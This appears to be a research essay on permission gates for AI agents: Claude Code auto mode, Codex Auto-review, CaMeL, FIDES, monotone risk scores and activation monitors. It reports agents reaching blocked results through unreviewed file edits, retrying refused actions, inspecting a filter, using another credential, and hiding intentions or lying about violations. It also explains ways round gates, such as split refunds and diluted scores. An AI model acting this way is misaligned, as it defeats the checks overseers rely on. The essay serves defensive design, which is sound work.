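This test's closest evidence about a metadata rule is the 93 file edits, which made up 36.8% of all actions. Tier 2 allows any edit inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects, and the judge never reviewed the change. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool at hand, not trying to evade the gate. It is still gaming by the definition used here, because the agent reached the same result through a route that the gate treats as safe.

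AmPermBench's set-up probably exaggerates this problem. In the benchmark, removing a line from the list counts as deleting the stored object, but editing a local list wouldn't delete anything from a real cloud storage service. Some firms do keep the settings of live systems in project files, though, and a harmless-looking edit to those files can take a service down.

The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no gate. The test used one model on simulated systems in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the judge.

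### Giving the judge better facts

One of those changes gave the judge the kind of facts it had lacked. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of those that got past the judge. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge explicit rules about handling data and more context, including whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. Pushing the same code can be routine or a leak depending on who can read the repository, and the text of the command may not show who can.

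Apollo then tested the judge on attacks that Apollo had withheld. The judge caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Including withheld attacks makes the result more convincing than a test on the shared attacks alone, but Anthropic added the facts and the rules at the same time, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed. The attacks were also designed to defeat the judge, so 7% isn't an estimate of its miss rate in ordinary use.

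Researchers have since reported harmful commands that still get past auto mode. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these reports because it isolates the effect of giving the judge better facts. It uses 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool from the project, and the tool also destroys a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, so a judge that sees only the request and command can't tell the two apart.

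With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues then replaced auto mode with their own gate, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the judge what changed before making the change permanent. Harm fell to 6.9% with the same agent and the same judging model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Because the test used that model as the judge, 62.7% isn't the error rate of the product that Anthropic ships. The researchers were also testing their own design, and they ran each task once.

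In a separate comparison outside Claude Code, they kept one judging model and varied what it could see.

| What the judge saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the effects that actually occurred | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the judge saw predicted effects, it stopped more of the harm than with the conversation alone but blocked just as many harmless commands, because a prediction couldn't rule out danger. When it saw the observed effects, it made fewer errors of both kinds. A better risk score would also reduce both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do.

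Accurate information doesn't make up for a poor judging model, though. When a weaker model was given the observed effects, needless blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The tests also didn't include agents or attackers that adapted to the gate. Wu and colleagues leave that to future work, and note that hostile code could detect the isolated copy or delay its damage.

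### Two comparisons that favour auto mode

Anthropic argues for making auto mode the default partly because, in its study, paid testers refused far fewer dangerous commands than the judge blocked. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that the judge still missed 11% of those commands. Anthropic's two other comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear.

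The first uses the May and June 2026 sessions, described earlier, that Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged for review. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, which would concentrate dangerous work in the manual group. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, there would be 63 sessions with serious harm per 100,000 manual sessions and 72 per 100,000 auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't report the real flagging rates, so the comparison can't show which mode is safer per session.

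For the second comparison, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using versions of Claude Code and Codex from July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded.

Auto mode's zero is very weak evidence that the gate works, because the models resisted almost all the attacks without it. With no permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, less than once in 720 attempts. The OpenAI result, which Anthropic presents as the worse one, is better evidence that a gate can help. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, although some of that reduction may have come from the sandbox.

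If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario are closely related, and counting each scenario once raises that limit to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who tailored them to the current models and to auto mode might do better.

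### The versions people now use

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made it the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. If a project's settings file specifies auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting and starts in the built-in default instead of the user's. That built-in default is now auto mode, so a downloaded project could apparently still override a user's choice of Manual mode. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps.

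Auto-review is a Codex setting that replaces the person who would otherwise answer approval requests. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an update on 5 August gave auto-review safer defaults for models with strong hacking skills. Codex had reached version 0.169.0 by 13 November, according to *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (Releasebot, 2026).

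The published error rates predate these versions. Anthropic's 17% comes from a judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's catch rates come from a reviewer running on GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer rates. Newer judges may well be better, but they also review newer agents, which may find ways past them that older agents didn't.

### What agents do after a refusal

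Both gates give the agent a reason when they refuse an action, and the agent then keeps working. Anthropic tells it to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. OpenAI similarly forbids pursuing the same outcome by indirect means, and tells the agent to continue only with a materially safer alternative or else ask the user. This makes needless blocks much less disruptive, since the agent usually loses one step instead of the whole session.

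It also gives the agent another chance to get a dangerous action through. Suppose each new version of a dangerous request has an independent 17% chance of passing. The agent then gets at least one version through 43% of the time if it tries three, and 84% of the time if it tries ten. Real errors are less independent, because a judge that refuses one version will probably refuse a similar one. But the chance still rises with every attempt, so both companies limit the number of refusals.

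| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Refusals in total | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |
| What happens at the limit | Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present | Codex interrupts the turn |

In Codex, any result other than a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals, so only the second limit catches an agent that mixes refused requests with harmless ones. The user can overrule a refusal, but this permits only one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer can refuse again. An override therefore doesn't loosen the gate for later requests, unlike the "always allow" rules that many users write.

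There is little public evidence about how agents use these second chances. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals, but not how often it tries a workaround first. The payroll company Gusto, which uses auto mode, saw a refusal in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the judge is effective, and it may be, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

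Ji and colleagues observed that when auto mode blocked commands to restart services, the agent tried them again one at a time. Many of those restarts were legitimate, so this may have been a reasonable way to find out which one had triggered the block. But an agent trying to get a forbidden restart past the judge would produce the same list of calls.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested agents against a much simpler gate, a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service without using a model. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission systems, so the results don't show how well auto mode or Auto-review works. Three coding agents worked through 90 steps behind the filter and tried to get past it in only five. All five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the filter blocked all 11 of its forbidden requests. In one run, after the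 filter blocked its first requests, that agent listed the programs running on its machine, including the filter.

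## Which designs stop a model from lowering its own risk score?

Dhuri's filter didn't use a model, so the agent couldn't persuade it. A learned risk score is easier to influence because it depends on facts the agent's choices help create. Developers can limit that influence by changing where the facts come from, how the score combines them, or how much damage the action can do. Each design blocks only some ways of lowering the score.

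### Measure the effect

The harness has three main ways to work out what a call would do without relying on the agent's description.

- **Rehearse the call.** To check the deletion of a supplier, the harness can open a database transaction, run the deletion, count the 2,701 records that disappear, and cancel the transaction before the change becomes permanent.
- **Query the target.** The harness can ask the payment system which card paid for an order, or the mail system how many addresses are on a list. Anthropic did something similar when it gave its judge the status of the code repository.
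- **Read the permissions.** For a script whose effects it can't predict, the harness can fall back on the limit set by the agent's credentials.

When the harness scores an action from its own measurements instead of the agent's description, the agent can lower its score only by requesting a different action or by changing whatever the harness measures.

This protection assumes that nothing changes between the measurement and the action. Suppose the agent asks to delete a folder that holds three test files, and while the request waits for approval, another step moves 12,000 customer records into the folder. The harness can avoid deleting the records by approving the deletion of the three named files instead of the folder, or by measuring the folder again just before the call runs.

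The gate should also treat a missing value as high risk whenever a lookup fails. If a missing record count defaults to 0, the agent can lower its score by making the count fail, for example by putting the deletion inside a script that the harness can't analyse. If lookups fail for 3% of the 700 calls a week that the harness can't verify as safe, this rule stops up to 21 more calls a week, which cost up to $42 to review at $2 each.

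The larger drawback is that someone has to write and maintain a lookup for each tool. Some effects are also hard to rehearse. Cancelling a transaction restores the database, but if the deletion triggered an email to the supplier, that email may already have gone out.

### Scores that added material can't lower

An agent can lower its risk score even when every fact is measured correctly, if several harmless facts can outweigh one bad one. Suppose a learned score adds 5 points for a refund to an unfamiliar card and subtracts 1 for each order lookup beforehand, because careful agents in the old records looked things up first. The gate stops anything that scores 3 or more, so it would stop the refund alone, but after three pointless lookups the refund scores 2 and goes through.

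A monotone score prevents this. A score is monotone if more risk evidence never lowers it. Let x be the list of risk signals for a request, with larger numbers meaning more risk, and let x′ be the list after the agent adds harmless-looking material. If the agent can't reduce any signal by adding material, the proof takes two lines:

1. Each signal in x′ is at least as large as the same signal in x, so f(x′) ≥ f(x).
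2. If f(x) ≥ τ, then f(x′) ≥ τ, so the gate still stops the request.

The idea comes from malware detection. Many detectors reduce a program to a list of features, such as the permissions it requests, and weigh the suspicious features against the innocent ones. An attacker can keep the malicious code and add innocent features until they outweigh the suspicious ones. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes an attack that cut a PDF detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33% by inserting content.

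Incer and colleagues proposed monotone classifiers for malware in 2018. According to Herzog and colleagues, Incer's team reported a drop of about 13% in detection rate, which it regarded as a trade-off for security. The rate drops because the classifier can no longer treat innocent features as evidence that a program is harmless, even when they really are.

Herzog and colleagues tried to avoid this loss. Their detector turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the highest value in each position instead of adding the values up, so extra features can't dilute a suspicious one. The final scoring step is monotone, meaning that raising any of these values can't lower the score. On Android apps, none of five families of attack evaded the detector, and it was about as accurate as the best unprotected detectors. But those attacks could only add material, and the researchers didn't address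 attacks that remove or disguise it.

An agent can do more than add material, so the developer has to choose the signals carefully. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), the developer can use any kind of score with signals that the attacker can hardly change, or a monotone score with signals that the attacker can only increase. The paper warns that histograms, which describe how values are distributed, typically don't qualify. Percentages have the same problem, because an agent can reduce the share of its calls that are risky by making more harmless ones.

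Several agent signals have a version that only rises.

| Signal the agent can lower | How it can do so | Version that only rises |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that are risky | Add harmless lookups | Number of risky calls so far |
| Amount of this refund | Split the refund | Total refunded so far |
| Refusals in a row | Mix in a permitted call | Total refusals so far |
| Untrusted text in recent messages | Continue until the text is no longer recent | A permanent mark once any untrusted text arrives |

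In these versions, the score rises only while the count continues, so the agent must not be able to reset the count by starting a new session or delegating to a second agent. But a count that never resets eventually stops every action. The shop could start a new count for each customer conversation and track refund totals separately.

A risk score that can only rise also can't reward an agent for making an action safer, such as by saving a good backup. A reasonable compromise is to let the score fall only when the harness itself has tested the improvement.

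### Limits that learning can't loosen

A monotone score can still have the wrong threshold, especially if the agent's requests shaped the records. The developer can put a fixed limit around the learned one and always apply the stricter of the two:

limit in force = the lower of the learned limit and the fixed limit

If the shop fixes the refund limit at $500 and the limit learned from the records is $200, the gate requires approval for refunds of $200 or more. If the learned limit is $800, the gate still requires approval at $500 or more. Learning can tighten the limit and later loosen it again, but never beyond $500. Similarly, a fixed rule that deleting a customer record always needs approval would stay in place no matter how many temporary records were deleted without harm.

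The companies that run the two best-known gates also use fixed limits. OpenAI (2026) says its own staff use Codex under requirements that administrators set and users can't override. These keep Codex inside a sandbox, block some websites, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Claude Code's "hard denies" are similar, and firms can add their own.

The guarantee holds only if the agent can't edit the rule or reach the same result through an action the rule doesn't mention. It also gives up some of the savings that a learned threshold was meant to provide. Suppose the shop makes 40 refunds a week between $500 and $800, averaging $650, and its records suggest that 1 in 2,000 is wrong. Reviewing all 40 costs $80. The expected loss without review is $13 a week, and a reviewer who catches 17% of mistakes would prevent about $2 of it.

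The fixed limit saves money only if the true error rate is above about 1 in 55, which is 36 times the rate in the records. If a mistake would cost $10,000 instead of $650, the limit breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 850, only 2.4 times the recorded rate. Fixed limits therefore make most sense for rare actions where mistakes are expensive, which also have the fewest records.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested hard limits using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks that also tests agents against planted instructions. The limits reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points even though a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

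### Totals across calls

An agent can get around a fixed limit on single payments by splitting a $1,200 refund into three payments of $400. A cumulative limit of $500 per order counts earlier payments too. The first $400 goes through, but the second would bring the total to $800, so the gate holds it for human approval.

Splitting the refund into smaller payments no longer helps. If the agent makes 13 payments of about $92, the gate stops the sixth because it would bring the total to about $554. Less than $500 goes out without review, no matter how the agent divides the refund.

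The harness has to reserve the money before it releases a call. Otherwise, if two $400 requests arrive together, it could check both against a total of $0 and release both. All agents that can issue refunds need to share the same total.

The new problem is choosing what to total over. Suppose the support agent makes 50 refunds a day, averaging $38.

| Total over | How the limit fails |
|---|---|
| Each session | The agent makes one $400 payment in each of three sessions |
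| Each order | A thief claims $400 on each of three orders |
| Each customer | A thief opens several accounts |
| All customers together | At $500 a day, the gate stops the fourteenth ordinary refund |

Limits on narrow totals are easy to get around and limits on broad ones stop honest work, so the shop can use several at once, such as $500 per order, $500 per customer in 30 days, and $5,000 a day overall. A thief with six accounts could still take $499 through each, or $2,994 in all, without reaching any limit, because ordinary refunds use only $1,900 of the daily limit.

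Other actions need totals too. The gate can count distinct people emailed or records deleted, so that it treats 1,000 single deletions as seriously as one deletion of 1,000 records. These totals will also stop some legitimate work, such as a customer's second large refund in a month.

### Tracking untrusted data with CaMeL

The gate can measure a refund correctly and still allow a theft if a planted instruction determined which card receives the money. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, restricts what any untrusted text can affect, rather than trying to detect which text is hostile.

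Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program: get the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each result in a variable that the planning model never sees.
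3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so it marks the address as untrusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address isn't one the user trusts, it can ask the user to approve the message.

Planted text can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the email. The text can still make the second model return the attacker's address, but the mark on that address lets the policy catch it. Willison's earlier design separated the two models but didn't mark the data, so it could still have sent the message to the attacker.

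*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy. That assumption fails for the support agent, because anyone can send it a message. The shop would have to treat its own standing instructions as the request and the customer's message as untrusted data. If the message reports a double charge, for example, the program might have the agent check the order and refund the duplicate to the card that paid.

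The planning model has to write this program without access to any results, so it needs information about what each tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers had to add this information to every tool description before the system completed a reasonable number of tasks. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and every approval they require adds to the user's fatigue.

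Estimates of how much usefulness CaMeL loses vary widely. Tallam and Miller put its completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for *SecureClaw*'s own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also found that, with its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but its usefulness collapsed. Both reruns came from researchers promoting rival designs, and different models or adaptations may explain part of the gap.

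Some of CaMeL's loss of usefulness may come from its structure, not from data tracking itself. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) achieved comparable usefulness and nearly perfect security with a single agent that works step by step, without a separate planner.

Planning ahead is harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of the best models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

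Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that such plans don't prevent. An attacker can't add a branch to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. In one example, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner, so the agent followed its routine for closing banners and clicked through to the attacker's site.

### Tracking untrusted data with FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planner see some results and choose each step as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it works:

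1. Each piece of data carries a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it.
2. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Anything derived from untrusted text is untrusted. If Ann and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol the other, only Bob may read a summary of both.
3. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
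4. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. The planner can then read the answer, which FIDES can restrict to a fixed form such as yes or no.
5. Before each call, a policy checks the labels. It can require that only trusted data influenced the choice of tool and recipient, and that the recipient may read everything in the message.

The labels are monotone, meaning that combining data never makes it more trusted. The exception is a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which a policy may accept even though it came from untrusted text. One such answer gives an attacker little control, but ten yes-or-no answers can select among 1,024 outcomes. A developer who allows this exception should therefore limit how often the planner can use it.

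Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (team chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

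Averaged over the four groups, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent 84%. The researchers counted 152 successful attacks on the unprotected agent and none with the policies on. These counts exclude a few cases that the benchmark scored as successes but the policies had blocked or allowed by design.

Better models reduce part of the loss. On the travel tasks, GPT-4o often misused the hidden variables, and switching to OpenAI's o1 raised completion from 41% to 68%. But many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. The support agent has the same problem whenever a customer's message has to determine what the agent does next.

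Later work has tried looser policies. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that agents completed 33.2% of harmless tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where each value came from. With only AgentDojo's built-in defence, they completed 83.7%. However, *SPA* (2026) notes that richer policies protect the user only if someone has written each tool's policy correctly.

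*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that FIDES records that untrusted text could have reached an action, but not how the text affected the model's reasoning. FIDES may therefore block calls that the text never influenced. Neither FIDES nor CaMeL prevents honest mistakes, because an agent can delete the wrong record using only trusted data.

These rules can be public, unlike a refund limit, which works better when the agent doesn't know it. According to *APPA* (2026), a successor to FIDES called Prudentia shows the model the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. The agent can satisfy such a rule only by keeping untrusted data out of the decision, which makes the action safer. Costa and colleagues add that a policy could check the agent's whole history of actions, which would let the same system enforce cumulative limits.

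### Make the action easier to undo

The harness can also reduce the risk itself, so that a lower score is correct.

- **Snapshots.** The harness saves a copy of the data before a deletion and stores it under credentials the agent doesn't have.
- **Staging.** The agent edits a separate copy, and the live system changes only after someone or something has checked the result.
- **Delayed sending.** An email waits in a queue before it goes out, and anyone on the staff can cancel it.

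Suppose 1 in 100 bulk emails contains a wrong price that would cost the shop $2,000. Sending an email immediately then has an expected loss of $20. If the shop holds each email for ten minutes and someone notices 60% of the errors in that time, the expected loss falls to $8. The delay helps only if someone reads the queue.

Because the harness makes the snapshot, the agent can't substitute an empty file. The shop still has to test that the snapshot restores, and notice any mistake before deleting the copy. If the shop restores its whole database at noon from a 9 a.m. snapshot, it loses every order placed in between, so it is better to restore only the deleted records. Keeping copies may also conflict with a customer's request to erase her data.

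These methods work only on systems the shop controls. *APPA* mentions two sandboxes, DeltaBox and Crab, that can save the state of running programs, but its own system doesn't roll back effects on the outside world. Restoring a snapshot can't undo the leak of an address or return money that a thief has withdrawn. Staging a payment helps only until the shop releases it. Delay also doesn't suit urgent actions, such as freezing an account during a theft.

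### Reading the model's internal state

All of these designs judge an agent by its actions and their effects. Another possibility is to look inside the model for signs that it represents an action as forbidden. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested this on four open models by reading their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

They built pairs of simulated tasks that differed in one fact. For example, a policy allowed the agent to export some data in one version but not in the other. They then fitted a weighted sum of the activations to separate unauthorised actions from permitted ones, including the same action in the version where it was allowed. They set the threshold to flag 10% of permitted critical actions.

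The readout gave an unauthorised action a higher score than a permitted one about 94% of the time. The gate checked this score just before each tool call. The first time it flagged a step in a task, the system adjusted the model's activations and had the model rewrite the step. After that, the system asked a simulated approver about each flagged step. The runs started from points where the agent had previously been about to break a rule, so the rates of rule-breaking without the gate are much higher than in ordinary use.

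| Model | Runs with a violation, no gate | Runs with a violation, with gate | Permitted work completed, no gate | Permitted work completed, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70% | 9% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 7% | 95.5% | 95% |
| Muse | 35% | 20% | 100% | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 78% | 60% | 93% | 93.5% |

The gate had to check every action. When it intervened only once, Gemma-4 committed 70% of the prevented violations later in the run. The simulated approver applied the task's own permission rules and never got tired, so a real reviewer would probably catch fewer violations.

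A language model that read the agent's written reasoning did about as well as the readout at the moment of decision. The readout's main advantage there was needing almost no computing power. The readout was also better at predicting whether an agent would later lie about a violation. When the researchers told the agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the readout ranked a coming lie above an honest report 81% of the time, compared with 65% for the language model.

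Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the readout detects the agent's belief that it lacks permission, so it misses cases where the agent wrongly believes it has permission. When a planted instruction appeared to come from the user, the agent believed it and the readout did not trigger. After the researchers refitted the readout on 29 tasks with such attacks, the gate cut the attack success rate from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss. The readout would probably also miss an honest mistake like the PocketOS deletion.

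Training could well erode the signal. The readout is a weighted sum of the model's activations, and a model can compute the same action with many different activations. If a flag makes a task fail during training, versions of the model that take the forbidden action without raising the sum will earn more reward. Similarly, when OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model learned to hide its intentions. Fayyazi and colleagues didn't test agents trained to evade the readout, but they cite other work in which optimisation defeated similar monitors.

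A developer can reduce this pressure by excluding the readout from the reward and not using it to choose between versions of the model. Even then, ordinary training changes the activations, so the developer has to refit and retest the readout after each update. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't see the model's activations.

### One gate for the support agent

The shop can combine most of these designs. Its gate would handle each request as follows:

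1. **Measure.** The harness looks up the order, the card that paid, the number of people or records affected, and any recovery route. A failed lookup counts as high risk.
2. **Apply fixed rules.** The gate refuses any refund to a card that didn't pay for the order, and any email that would send customer data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Staff handle the exceptions, such as a customer who has lost her card.
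3. **Check the totals.** A person must approve any refund that would bring the total to $500 for an order, $500 for a customer in 30 days, or $5,000 for the day.
4. **Make the action reversible.** Deleted records stay for 30 days in a bin that the agent can't empty, and bulk emails wait for ten minutes.
5. **Apply the learned score.** A monotone score uses the measured facts and the running counts. Its threshold stays frozen between updates, and random audits check what it lets through.

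This gate allows the routine $38 refund but blocks the refund to the card from the attached file. It stops the split refund at the second payment. It allows the manager's deletion of 12,000 records because the shop can restore them.

No published test appears to cover this combination, so the weekly figures below are invented. Of 10,000 calls, the harness verifies 9,300 as harmless, and the other 700 include all 50 dangerous calls.

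| What the gate does with the 700 calls | Calls | Dangerous calls among them |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses them under a fixed rule | 40 | 20 |
| Asks a person because of a total | 25 | 8 |
| Asks a person because of the learned score | 55 | 10 |
| Lets them run | 580 | 12 |

The gate misses 12 of the 50 dangerous calls (24%) and stops 82 of the 9,950 harmless ones (0.8%). A reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous calls would refuse three of the 18 they see. In total, 27 dangerous calls would run. If staff undo nine of them in time, the other 18 cause lasting damage.

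The fixed rules prevent far more harm here than the reviewer does. Refusing the 25 calls that exceed a total, and having staff restart those refunds from the original order, could stop all eight dangerous calls among them. The number of dangerous calls that run would then fall from 27 to about 20, but staff would have extra work on 17 legitimate refunds.

Even then, the gate would miss several kinds of harm:

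- **A false claim.** A customer says that a $60 lamp arrived broken when it didn't. The order, card and amount are all correct.
- **Theft across many accounts.** Six accounts can still take $2,994 in a day without reaching a limit.
- **A bad choice among permitted actions.** A planted message persuades the agent to cancel an order that the customer wanted to keep.
- **Errors in trusted records.** If the shop's database lists the wrong email address for a customer, the harness will confirm that address as correct.
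- **Damage that nobody notices in time.** The bin deletes its records after 30 days, whether or not anyone has checked them.
- **Actions that bypass the gate.** If the agent finds another credential, as the PocketOS agent did, it may be able to reach the database without going through the harness's checks.
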